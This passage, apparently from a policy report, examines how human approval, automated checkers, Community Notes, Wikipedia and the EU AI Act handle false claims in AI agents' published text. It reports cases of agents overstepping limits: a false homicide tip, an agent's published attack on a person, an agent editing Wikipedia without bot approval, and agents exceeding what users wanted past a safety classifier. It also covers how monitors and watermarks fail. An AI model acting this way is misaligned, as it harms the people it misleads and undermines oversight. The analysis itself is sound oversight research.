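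The approval can still be wrong. Tiltack and colleagues state that their design does not protect against "an authority that approves a false claim". An email claiming Heifer's endorsement could link to Heifer's genuine letter and pass the first check, even though the letter was a refusal. But anyone who questioned the claim could follow the record to that letter.

The researchers tested the rules on computer models covering 110,764 possible states but have not tried them with a working publisher. The scheme seems better suited to a scientific report than to 200 emails a day.

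### A sarcastic remark in a meeting

An unchecked message can cause further errors if the agent also saves its contents. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) gives a hypothetical example. An agent asked to summarise a meeting and email the summary to a client mistakes a sarcastic comment for a formal agreement. It also saves the summary to a memory it shares with other agents, which then treat the agreement as fact.

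Suppose the comment was "Sure, and we'll do the first year for free." The operator could intervene at four points.

If an agent's meeting summary misreads a speaker's tone, a reviewer who attended the meeting would spot the mistake at once, before the agent emails the summary. A reviewer who wasn't there might compare the summary with the transcript, which records the words but not the tone, and approve it. Showing the claim beside its source would make this error look more credible, so the choice of reviewer matters more than how the claim is displayed.

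An approval step for outgoing email would not cover a summary saved to shared memory, because the text stays within the operator's control and saving it is not a publishing action. The operator needs a separate rule for these summaries, such as marking each entry as unconfirmed until an attendee approves it.

If stored facts expire after seven days, an agent has to confirm this one again before using it in the second week. Expiry offers no protection in the first week, and it won't help later if the agent checks the fact against its own email to the client. The agent has to check with an attendee or against a signed contract.

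When someone discovers the mistake, the operator has to delete the entry, find whatever other agents have built on it, and write to the client. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring "invalidation lag", the time between a correction and the removal of the outdated entry. If agents consult the entry ten times an hour and removal takes six hours, they use the false agreement 60 more times. The operator can't recall the email, so the client has to rely on a second one that contradicts it.

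Zhang and colleagues also suggest tracking how often high-impact actions go ahead without a recorded approval. They did not test these measures, but most are easy to calculate from an ordinary log.

### How well reviewers perform

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of requests for permission. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

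Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured, and they had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to justify relying less on human approval, but the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

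Reviewers may catch false claims in emails more or less often than they catch dangerous commands. Many false claims are harder to spot because, unlike a dangerous command, they can't be recognised from the text alone. But people seem to read prose more critically, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different one.

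Careful reviewers can still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Someone who carefully rereads an email about Heifer without opening Heifer's letter makes the same mistake.

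Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants gave their own answer before seeing an AI recommendation, and they switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

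These rates are low, probably partly because participants decided before they saw the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that this order reduces over-reliance. A reviewer normally sees the agent's draft first. For important claims, an operator could reverse this by asking the reviewer "What did Heifer reply?" before showing the draft. The experiment also measured only how often people follow wrong advice, not how often they miss a problem that is missing from the AI's advice, which is the more common danger when approving an email.

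Human review can work very well under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors have a big advantage in checking these notes because they were at the appointment. They find omissions harder to catch because nothing on the page shows what is missing.

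*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of this evidence comes from controlled studies of artificial tasks. None of these studies measured how many false claims a reviewer catches in an agent's outgoing emails, so the catch rates in this report's illustrations are assumptions.

### A second model as checker

Reading all 200 messages at three minutes each takes ten hours a day, more than one full-time job. If each took 4.5 minutes, the average time clinicians needed to edit a draft note in a simulation, the total would be 15 hours. To reduce this work, a second model could read the messages and send only the doubtful ones to a person.

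A checker's instructions can greatly affect how many unsupported answers it accepts. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, tested automated checkers on 900 AI-written answers that people had already compared with their sources. Of these, 302 contained unsupported statements. A checker from a working product accepted 291 of the 302, while a simpler one running on the same model accepted 41.

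| | Unsupported answers accepted | Supported answers accepted | Share of published answers with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 100% | 33.6% |
| Product's checker | 96.4% | 95.2% | 33.8% |
| Simpler checker | 13.6% | 66.9% | 9.3% |

Published answers were no more reliable with the product's checker than without one. The checker had to judge several things at once, including whether the answer met the request and covered the topic, while a simpler checker only had to decide whether the source supported every factual statement. Judging everything together may have led the product's checker to pass helpful answers that contained an unsupported sentence.

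The simpler checker also rejected a third of the good answers, so it is better used to choose what a person should read than to make the final decision. If its rates carried over to the agent with 200 messages, it would hold about 63 true messages and 9 of the 10 false ones. A person would then need 3.6 hours to read the 72 held messages.

Models already do well at authorising actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most user approvals with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic says the classifier often identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, and warns that it can't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

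This classifier would make a poor fact-checker because it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the documents the agent has read. Anthropic hides the documents partly to keep planted instructions from reaching the classifier, and accepts that the classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent made up a detail such as a job number. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision. A fact-checker should ignore those explanations too, but it needs the documents.

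A second check adds little if both checkers make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of false claims independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same claims, 20% still do. Anthropic's experiment suggests that people and models make some of the same mistakes. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. Using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

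Two models may be more likely to share biases, especially if they are related. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) used one Gemini model to judge another's work on 60 cases and could not rule out a shared bias. The judge agreed with one human evaluator 80% of the time and with another 73% of the time, but the 73% was only slightly better than chance. Models can also influence each other. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false verdict from an earlier check can change a model's judgement even when the model can inspect the evidence. Telling the model to ignore earlier verdicts only partly solves the problem, because it also removes helpful corrections.

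A second look helps most when it adds new evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model sometimes stated a conclusion without making an important check that was available. When the researchers replayed selected cases and supplied the missing evidence, the model corrected every claim, but it corrected none when the check returned no information. In a separate test of 64 cases, a rule that made the check automatic improved accuracy. A second model set-up didn't have the problem, so the benefit depends on the model.

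A checker that saw only the agent's source would still approve a rumour the agent had copied accurately, like the one about the kettles. To catch the rumour, the checker would have to look for independent evidence, and a web search might return the same forum thread.

### The case against approving everything

The main objection to universal approval is that it removes much of the reason to use an agent, and vendors loosen approval requirements for the same reason. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

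Requiring approval for everything can also lead users to turn it off, because the requests become tiresome. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned on automatic approval, some of whom would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a person more requests can make a system less safe, because each request uses up attention. Suppose a tired reviewer spends ten hours reading all 200 messages and catches 30% of the false ones, so that seven go out. If the reviewer instead reads only the 72 that a checker held back and catches 70% of the false ones among them, about four go out, and the work takes 3.6 hours. The catch rates are invented, and the advantage depends on the checker holding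 back the right messages. The product's checker in Alpay and Alpay's test would have let nearly all the false ones through unread.

These objections are strongest for agents that send many messages, but approval would not have been an unreasonable burden even for the AI Village's Claude agents, which tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. One person could have reviewed each day's emails, about 21, in just over an hour. MJ Rathbun's operator would have needed only a few minutes to read the attack on Shambaugh.

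An operator can also test whether its approvals have become a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests adding test proposals that contain a serious error, with software that blocks any the reviewer approves. For an agent that sends email, a few test drafts a week containing invented endorsements would be enough.

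## How Community Notes and Wikipedia check what agents submit

When an operator doesn't check what an agent writes, the site that receives the text has the last chance to stop a false claim before readers see it. The site can review the text or restrict who may submit it. Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X, lets approved AI writers propose notes and has volunteers judge each one. Wikipedia also depends on volunteers, but it mostly restricts who may use automated tools to edit and what they may use them for.

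### How an AI writer gets in

A community note is a short correction or piece of context, usually with a link to a source. Contributors, who are ordinary X users, write notes and rate each other's, and X displays a note under the post only if the ratings are good enough. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work at X, describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* how the company opened this system to AI writers in September 2025. If X displayed a false note, readers would see a wrong correction under a post that may be true.

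1. The operator links the AI writer to an X account with a verified email address and phone number.
2. The writer submits 50 test notes. At least 95% must have links that load, and an abuse filter must pass at least 98%. Another model predicts whether raters would find the notes relevant and free of opinion.
3. Once approved, the writer receives lists of posts that users have questioned and proposes notes on them. Raters see a notice that AI wrote the note.
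4. X raises or lowers the writer's daily limit according to how its notes do.

None of the entry tests compares a note with its source, so a link can pass even if the linked page doesn't support the note.

An AI writer's daily limit depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes they reached a decision on, the limit falls to two. By comparison, X displays 10.4% of human notes that have had a fair chance of a decision, and raters reject 9.0%, for a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

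### How the score works

Raters can call a note "helpful" (worth 1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X's software then looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings in this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) explains that the software gives similar viewpoint numbers to raters who judge the same notes alike. It does this without data on anyone's politics. When a rater's and a note's viewpoint numbers have the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. Support that comes from shared opinions therefore tends to count towards this viewpoint term rather than the note's helpfulness.

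According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (November 2026), a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear under a post. It must also pass other tests, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) puts the rejection threshold at a helpfulness score of −0.08. Notes that score between −0.08 and 0.40 stay undecided, and the public doesn't see them.

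Suppose two notes respond to a false claim about a senator's voting record. Note A calls the post "another smear". Note B links to the record and gives the date of the vote. The same 100 people rate both notes. Of these, 80 have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, assume the overall mean is 0.2 and everyone is equally lenient.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 80 | 80 | 64 |
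| "Helpful" ratings from the 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Total "helpful" ratings | 80 | 80 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches how they voted. For Note B, it gives 0.8 for both groups. A simple vote would have scored the two notes equally. Under X's rule, the larger group can't get a note displayed just by outnumbering the smaller one.

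The example leaves out a penalty for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that contribute no helpfulness:

final score = raw score × ratings ÷ (ratings + 9)

With 100 ratings, Note B's 0.6 shrinks only to 0.55. With ten ratings that were just as favourable, it would shrink to 0.32, and X would not display the note. The note would need 18 such ratings to appear.

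### Agreement and accuracy

The score measures accuracy only indirectly, through agreement between people who usually disagree. People who dislike a note's conclusion have a reason to look for mistakes in it, so both sides should be less likely to approve a false note. This fails if both sides share a misconception, or if nobody opens the linked source. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it came out in 2024, before X allowed AI writers.

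The system can also hold back good notes. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that it needs more than one number to represent viewpoints. People divided between left and right, but also, largely independently, over what seemed to be trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note that cites a health agency could appeal to both Democrats and Republicans who trust the agency and still not be displayed. The researchers caution that some of these notes may have been less helpful.

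### How AI-written notes have done

Two studies of AI writers on Community Notes seem to contradict each other. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that proposed 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared these with human notes on the same posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers every note from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by AI writers.

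| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Displayed, R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected, Li and Bakker | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Rejected, R Street | 2.3% | 4.1% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write notes on any post, including ones hardly anyone has seen. R Street's comparison therefore favors the AI writers. Li and Bakker's comparison instead favors the human writers. X gave their AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it, and where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the penalty for few ratings lowered the AI notes' scores.

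To get around this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Individual ratings also favoured the AI notes, by about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale among centrist and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Because Community Notes relies on agreement between opposing sides, this result is much weaker than the average suggests.

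Both studies may also have counted some AI text as human. R Street identified AI notes by the kind of account that submitted them, so a contributor who pasted in a ChatGPT answer would count as a human writer.

Once proposed, AI notes get a decision only slightly faster than human notes, with R Street finding median waits of 6.0 and 6.3 hours. The time savings come from writing the notes sooner. On posts where X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, and someone else both proposed a note, the AI's note was first 60% of the time. Writing notes sooner could matter a lot, because Laprevotte reports that displayed notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most of its readers have already seen it and left.

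The most common complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a note on a post that was only a joke. Neither study measured how often AI notes were false, so the low rejection rates show that raters rarely disliked the notes, but are weaker evidence that the notes were right.

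AI now writes much of what readers see on Community Notes. An early analysis in Columbia Journalism Review put AI's share of the notes displayed each day at 5 to 10%. R Street, whose data ended in March 2026, thought AI might write 10 to 20% of all notes by midyear. By May, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of displayed notes, according to the news site Indicator. In June, the Community Writer alone proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those displayed.

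### What the designers worried about

Some of these problems were predictable. Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for letting AI write notes while only people rate them in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Several of them worked on Community Notes at X, and they were frank about what might go wrong.

Their most serious worry was that models trained to earn high ratings would learn to write notes that were persuasive but wrong. A better model could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot. X has since done the kind of training they had in mind. The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, one of which X trained on what people had previously found helpful. (Grok's own replies on X, by contrast, appear without anyone's approval.)

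The Community Writer checks some of its evidence. If a post contains an image or video, another model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the note's sources. A note claiming that a photo is old must link to a page that shows exactly the same photo. This is a better test than checking whether a link loads, but it mainly helps with images and video. Li and colleagues also suggested having one AI argue against a note and another argue for it, so that raters could judge an argument instead of having to assess the note from scratch.

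They also feared that AI would produce more notes than people could rate. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings that Miller and colleagues describe as the effective minimum for display. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every test except the helpfulness score. About a third had good enough ratings on average but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 69% received no ratings from established contributors after the first three days, so notes marked "needs more ratings" often never appear.

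R Street estimates that if people rated all 7,040 neglected AI notes in its data, X would display another 6,193. That seems optimistic because it assumes the notes people skipped are as good as the ones they rated. Contributors may have skipped some because they weren't worth rating.

X's remedy is to use fewer ratings. The Community Writer deletes a note that seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. It wrote more than half of the displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings. Laprevotte instead proposes displaying a note once its support is at least as strong, on several measures, as that of notes X has already displayed. Applied to past ratings, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, which raters liked about as much as the notes that only X's rule had displayed.

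Another worry was that people would stop writing notes if machines wrote most of them. In March 2026, R Street still found a fairly stable 54,000 to 70,000 human notes a month, but its data end just before AI writers began writing more than half of the displayed notes. Losing the human writers would leave gaps, since 30% of the posts with a displayed note in June had no AI proposal. The share of notes rated helpful was already falling in May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), so AI writers didn't start that decline.

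Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft "collaborative notes" and revise them using contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and that the notes improved most when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X displayed these notes less often than those written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

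### Tom's Wikipedia articles

In March 2026 an agent called Tom, run by Bryan Jacobs, wrote Wikipedia articles through an account named TomWikiAssist. The articles' subjects included Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, two ideas from AI safety research. An administrator called Chaotic Enby blocked the account because Tom didn't have the approval that Wikipedia requires before an operator runs a bot.

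404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent, TomWikiAssist, published several blog posts after the ban complaining about its treatment. In one of them, *The Interrogation*, it accepted the block as fair because it had been editing at scale without approval, but it objected to editors then questioning it about who was running it and why. One editor, Chaotic Enby, asked whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to do so itself. The agent answered that Jacobs had set a general direction and it had chosen the articles. Jacobs hadn't reviewed the edits before they went live.

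One editor tried a cruder test, twice posting a string of text known to trigger the safety filters of Claude models. The agent pointed out the string and wrote that it had no effect. An administrator later stopped the account from posting even on its own discussion page.

The editors wanted a person who could answer for the articles, and the agent, Tom, couldn't do that in any way that mattered to them. A human editor who keeps adding false statements can lose a reputation built over years. Tom acknowledged that Wikipedia's procedures assume someone who "persists across sessions", which it did not clearly do.

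The agent defended its edits by writing that they "cited verifiable sources." A source is verifiable if a reader can find it and check it, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked it or that it supports the sentence it follows. By the agent's account, editors hardly discussed the articles' content, so the dispute doesn't settle whether the articles were accurate. MJ Rathbun's version of its dispute with Scott Shambaugh is also a good reason not to rely too heavily on an agent's own account of a dispute.

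Wikipedia requires approval for bots, and in March 2026 editors of its English-language edition also prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, whether a person or an agent submits the text. They made exceptions for translation and for light copyediting of an editor's own writing, but a person has to check the results. Since 2025 administrators have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed AI output, such as references to works that don't exist.

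### What each approach asks of volunteers

Judging every submission takes a lot of work. R Street counted 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed, including ratings of notes that X didn't display. R Street estimates that each rating takes a minute and a half, so each displayed AI note took 7.6 hours of volunteer time. Each displayed human note took 908 ratings, or nearly 23 hours.

One careful person could check a note against its source in minutes. X uses hundreds of ratings so that the decision doesn't depend on trusting any one person. It can gather that many because it has a vast number of users who each give a little time.

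Checking what agents submit would be much harder on Wikipedia. If an article has 30 citations and an editor needs three minutes to compare each one with the text, checking them all takes an hour and a half, far longer than an agent takes to write the next article. An administrator can block an unapproved bot in a few minutes without first finding an error. The block stops new articles from that account, but someone still has to deal with the ones already online.

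On Community Notes, an unrated note stays hidden, so when there are too few raters, misleading posts go uncorrected but no unchecked note appears. Wikipedia, by contrast, published Tom's edits before anyone there had examined them, and a false statement that no one noticed would have stayed up. Restricting who may submit therefore makes more sense for Wikipedia than for Community Notes.

These checks also keep some accurate work from appearing. If Tom's articles were sound, Wikipedia's readers gained nothing from the block. AI writers on X have produced notes that people with different views find useful, although a note about one post is much easier to get right than an encyclopedia article.

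### Whether honesty pays

Restrictions can also encourage agents to hide what they are. Tom's account name strongly suggested it was an agent, and when editors asked, it told them that no person had reviewed its edits. The same articles might have attracted less attention under an ordinary account name. Wikipedia offers approval to bots, but an agent that writes articles has little reason to apply when the rules prohibit its text anyway.

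On X, a declared AI writer gets lists of posts that need notes and can earn the right to submit hundreds a day. It must first pass entry tests, and only 32 of the 65 accounts that began them went on to submit a note for rating. The tests also give operators some reason to cheat, since one who expects to fail could register the agent as a human contributor and avoid both the tests and the AI notice.

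This is a weakness of restrictions, but not a good enough reason for Wikipedia to drop them. Most operators in the documented incidents weren't trying to deceive anyone, and a clear rule can stop a well-meaning operator who reads it. The rule also helps with operators who hide their bots, because editors can block an account once they establish that it is an undeclared bot, without first arguing over every sentence.

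Most sites that receive agents' messages can't copy Community Notes. A police department can't show murder tips to hundreds of strangers, and a charity may have one person reading its inbox. They could still use daily limits like X's. A site might accept a few messages a day from a declared agent, hold them until staff have checked them, and raise the limit if they prove accurate. The site would need a way to recognise agents, such as the signature that ChatGPT's cloud browser attaches to its requests. It would also have to read what they send, because if it discards every signed message, operators who want a reply will switch to a browser that doesn't sign.

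## Labelling, provenance and legal responsibility

Websites could recognise agents more easily if the law made agents identify themselves. The European Union has required this since 2 August 2026, under Article 50 of its AI Act. Three of the duties in that article affect text that agents publish:

- AI systems that deal directly with people must tell them that they are dealing with an AI.
- AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can detect.
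- Anyone who uses AI professionally to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

None of the three duties requires the text to be true. The first two fall on a system's "provider", the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. The third falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which normally means an agent's operator. A company that builds and uses its own customer-service agent is both provider and deployer.

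Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law. Most of the documented incidents happened before August 2026 or outside the EU, but they help test what the rules would cover.

### Which duties apply now

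An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 began to apply. It postponed some of the Act's other deadlines, but the law firm COBALT (2026) notes that the date for Article 50 stayed the same.

The only extension gave providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The guidelines limit it to marking, although the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a web page of questions and answers, seems to give deployers the same extension. Both dates have now passed, so all three duties apply.

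Whether the disclosure duty applies depends on the date of publication. If an agent wrote an election article in July and its operator published it unreviewed in September, the article needed a label.

### When an agent has to say what it is

An agent that emails a stranger falls under the first duty, even though the stranger didn't start the exchange. The European Commission gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top. Providers often can't know whom an agent will contact, so they have to build it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the agent must also say it is an AI if someone asks.

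Under the guidelines, an agent should also name the person it is acting for. The email to Rob Pike named a Claude model instead of Sage, so it would not have met this expectation. The expectation could be challenged, because the Commission's own summary of Article 50 mentions only telling people they are dealing with an AI.

The Commission says disclosure is insufficient if it relies only on a notice in the terms and conditions, a mark that only software can read, or a vague word such as "assistant". The signature that ChatGPT's cloud browser attaches to its requests would not satisfy this duty by itself, because the person reading a submitted form never sees it. The account name TomWikiAssist might also be too vague, and the emails from "Michael Chen" of Acutus would be a much clearer breach.

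There is an exception if it's obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. It points out that people can know chatbots exist and still not recognise one.

An AI agent doesn't have to identify itself when a person properly reviews its draft and sends it as their own message, because the recipient is then dealing with that person. But the agent isn't exempt just because a person could have reviewed the draft. If a ChatGPT user approves an email without reading it, the email seems to need a notice, though it wouldn't if the user had read it carefully. OpenAI can't easily tell the two cases apart, so the safest design would add a notice to both.

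The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A provider that tested a model on live European websites, as Anthropic did in the test that produced the false homicide tip, couldn't rely on this exemption.

### Text on matters of public interest

The third duty covers far fewer texts. It applies only to published text, which the European Commission takes to mean text that a fairly large number of unrelated people can read. Private correspondence doesn't count, even if it's for work, so the duty wouldn't have covered the AI Village's emails about Heifer, however many charities received them.

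The text must also be meant to inform the public about something relevant to society at large. The Commission's examples include a newspaper's summary of a town council decision, an article comparing diets for people with a disease, and a storm warning. The rule doesn't cover novels, advertisements or most product descriptions, but it can cover a company's marketing if that makes claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. In a shop's newsletter with thousands of subscribers, the rumour about a rival's recalled kettle would probably need a label, but a false claim that the shop's own kettle boils water in 30 seconds probably wouldn't.

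It's less clear whether MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh would count as text on a matter of public interest. The dispute is of little interest to society at large, although the agent presented it as an example of prejudice against AI. A false statement about a private person can do serious harm without meeting that test, so this duty offers private people little protection.

### The human review exemption

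A publisher can leave off the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's standard for review requires the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and to examine the substance of the text, at minimum by checking the facts. Correcting spelling, running an automated check or giving quick approval isn't enough. If an AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer signs off, the exemption no longer applies, much as an approval lapses under the Publication Authority proposal.

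Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The publisher should also make it easy to find the identity and contact details of the person or organisation responsible.

Acutus would fail on both counts, since it named no editors and its records show only a hurried approval. The Commission gives a very similar example of inadequate review, in which an AI checks AI-written articles and a human editor glances over the grammar before publication.

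On Community Notes, hundreds of people may judge an AI-written note before X displays it. They are volunteers rather than people with professional knowledge of the subject, and none of them takes legal responsibility for the note. An AI note about an election would probably need a label, even though far more people had judged it than would normally review a newspaper article. The labelling exemption depends on both how much checking the text received and whether an identifiable person can answer for it.

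The main argument for the exemption is that it rewards checking. A publisher that thinks a label will put readers off can avoid one by paying someone to check the facts, which does more for accuracy than a label would. But the incentive is weak for a publisher that doesn't mind the label, because adding an icon costs almost nothing and lets it publish without checking anything.

A false claim can also pass a genuine review, and readers then get no notice that AI wrote it. This drawback seems acceptable if the reviews happen, but it may be hard to establish that they do. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields of the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling, publishers that sign the code must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how they organise reviews, but they don't have to record each review.

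An authority could catch the worst cases by comparing the number of articles a site publishes with the number of editors it employs. An editor who reviews 200 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each, whatever the site promises in its written policy.

### Signed records and watermarks

The code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission, also describes how providers should mark AI content. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the duty to mark content. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part on marking. X, which runs Grok, isn't on the list.

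Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that no single technique works well enough for most content. The code requires both a signed record and a watermark for images, audio, video and some document files.

A signed record is a basic provenance record, which is data attached to content that shows who or what made it and how it was changed. It works in four steps:

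1. The AI system creates a file and adds a note to its metadata, the information stored alongside the visible content. The note states that AI generated or altered the content.
2. The system signs the note digitally and adds the time.
3. Someone who receives the file opens it in software that checks the signature. If anyone has altered the signed information, the check fails.
4. The software shows the result, including the name of the AI system and its maker if the provider chose to add them.

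The code doesn't name a technology, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that C2PA is the only existing standard that meets its criteria for signed metadata.

Signed provenance records do little for most of what agents publish. Plain text has no metadata, so a blog comment, a wiki edit or a message typed into a form can't carry one. A document file can, but copying a paragraph from it into an email doesn't copy the record.

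For plain text, the code therefore requires only a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the text itself. The model can add it while writing, or other software can add it afterwards. When someone copies the text, the pattern is copied too.

Bontcheva and colleagues require a watermark only for text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. They concede that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable than those in very long text. MJ Rathbun's attack, at about 1,100 words, would have been long enough to need a watermark, but the three-sentence tip to the Philadelphia police would have had neither a watermark nor a signed record.

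A watermark doesn't carry over when someone retells a claim. If a journalist repeats an agent's false statement in their own words, the new sentence contains none of the marked text. If another AI system paraphrases the statement, that system's provider has to mark the result, but the new mark shows only that an AI produced this version, not where the claim came from. Watermarks are therefore of limited use for tracing how a false claim spread.

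### Who can check for a mark

The code requires providers to offer a tool for detecting hidden marks, normally free of charge. However, because results for plain-text watermarks can be misleading, providers may restrict that tool to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as the police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. A charity would probably qualify, but a volunteer programmer like Shambaugh might not.

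Some arithmetic shows why misleading results are a problem. Suppose a police department receives 1,000 long tips, 20 of which come from agents. A detector recognises 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of text by people. These rates are invented for illustration. The number of tips it flags is

agents' tips flagged + people's tips flagged = 20 × 0.80 + 980 × 0.02 = 16 + 19.6 ≈ 36.

More than half of the flagged tips come from people. If the department discarded every flagged tip, it would lose about 20 genuine witnesses to get rid of 16 agents. The detector could be quite helpful if the department used the flag only to decide which tips to check first.

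For now, a reader may also have to try more than one company's watermark detector. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so a negative result from one detector would have shown little. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Freshfields lists ways to do this, including a shared detector or a readable sign in the content that points to the right detector.

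Alternatively, the provider could log everything its system writes and compare a suspicious text with the log. This could identify even a three-sentence tip, provided nobody had changed the wording. Bontcheva and colleagues allow logging only as an optional addition to watermarks, with limits on how long companies keep the text. Caution is justified because the log would also contain people's private letters and medical questions.

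Even a perfect detector would show only that AI wrote a text, not whether the text is true. A watermark may identify the company behind the AI system, but it probably won't identify the operator, because the European Commission wants marking to show how content was made and advises against processing information about its creator to do so. This protects privacy, but a watermark in the attack on Shambaugh would probably have left the operator anonymous.

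### What readers can conclude from a missing label

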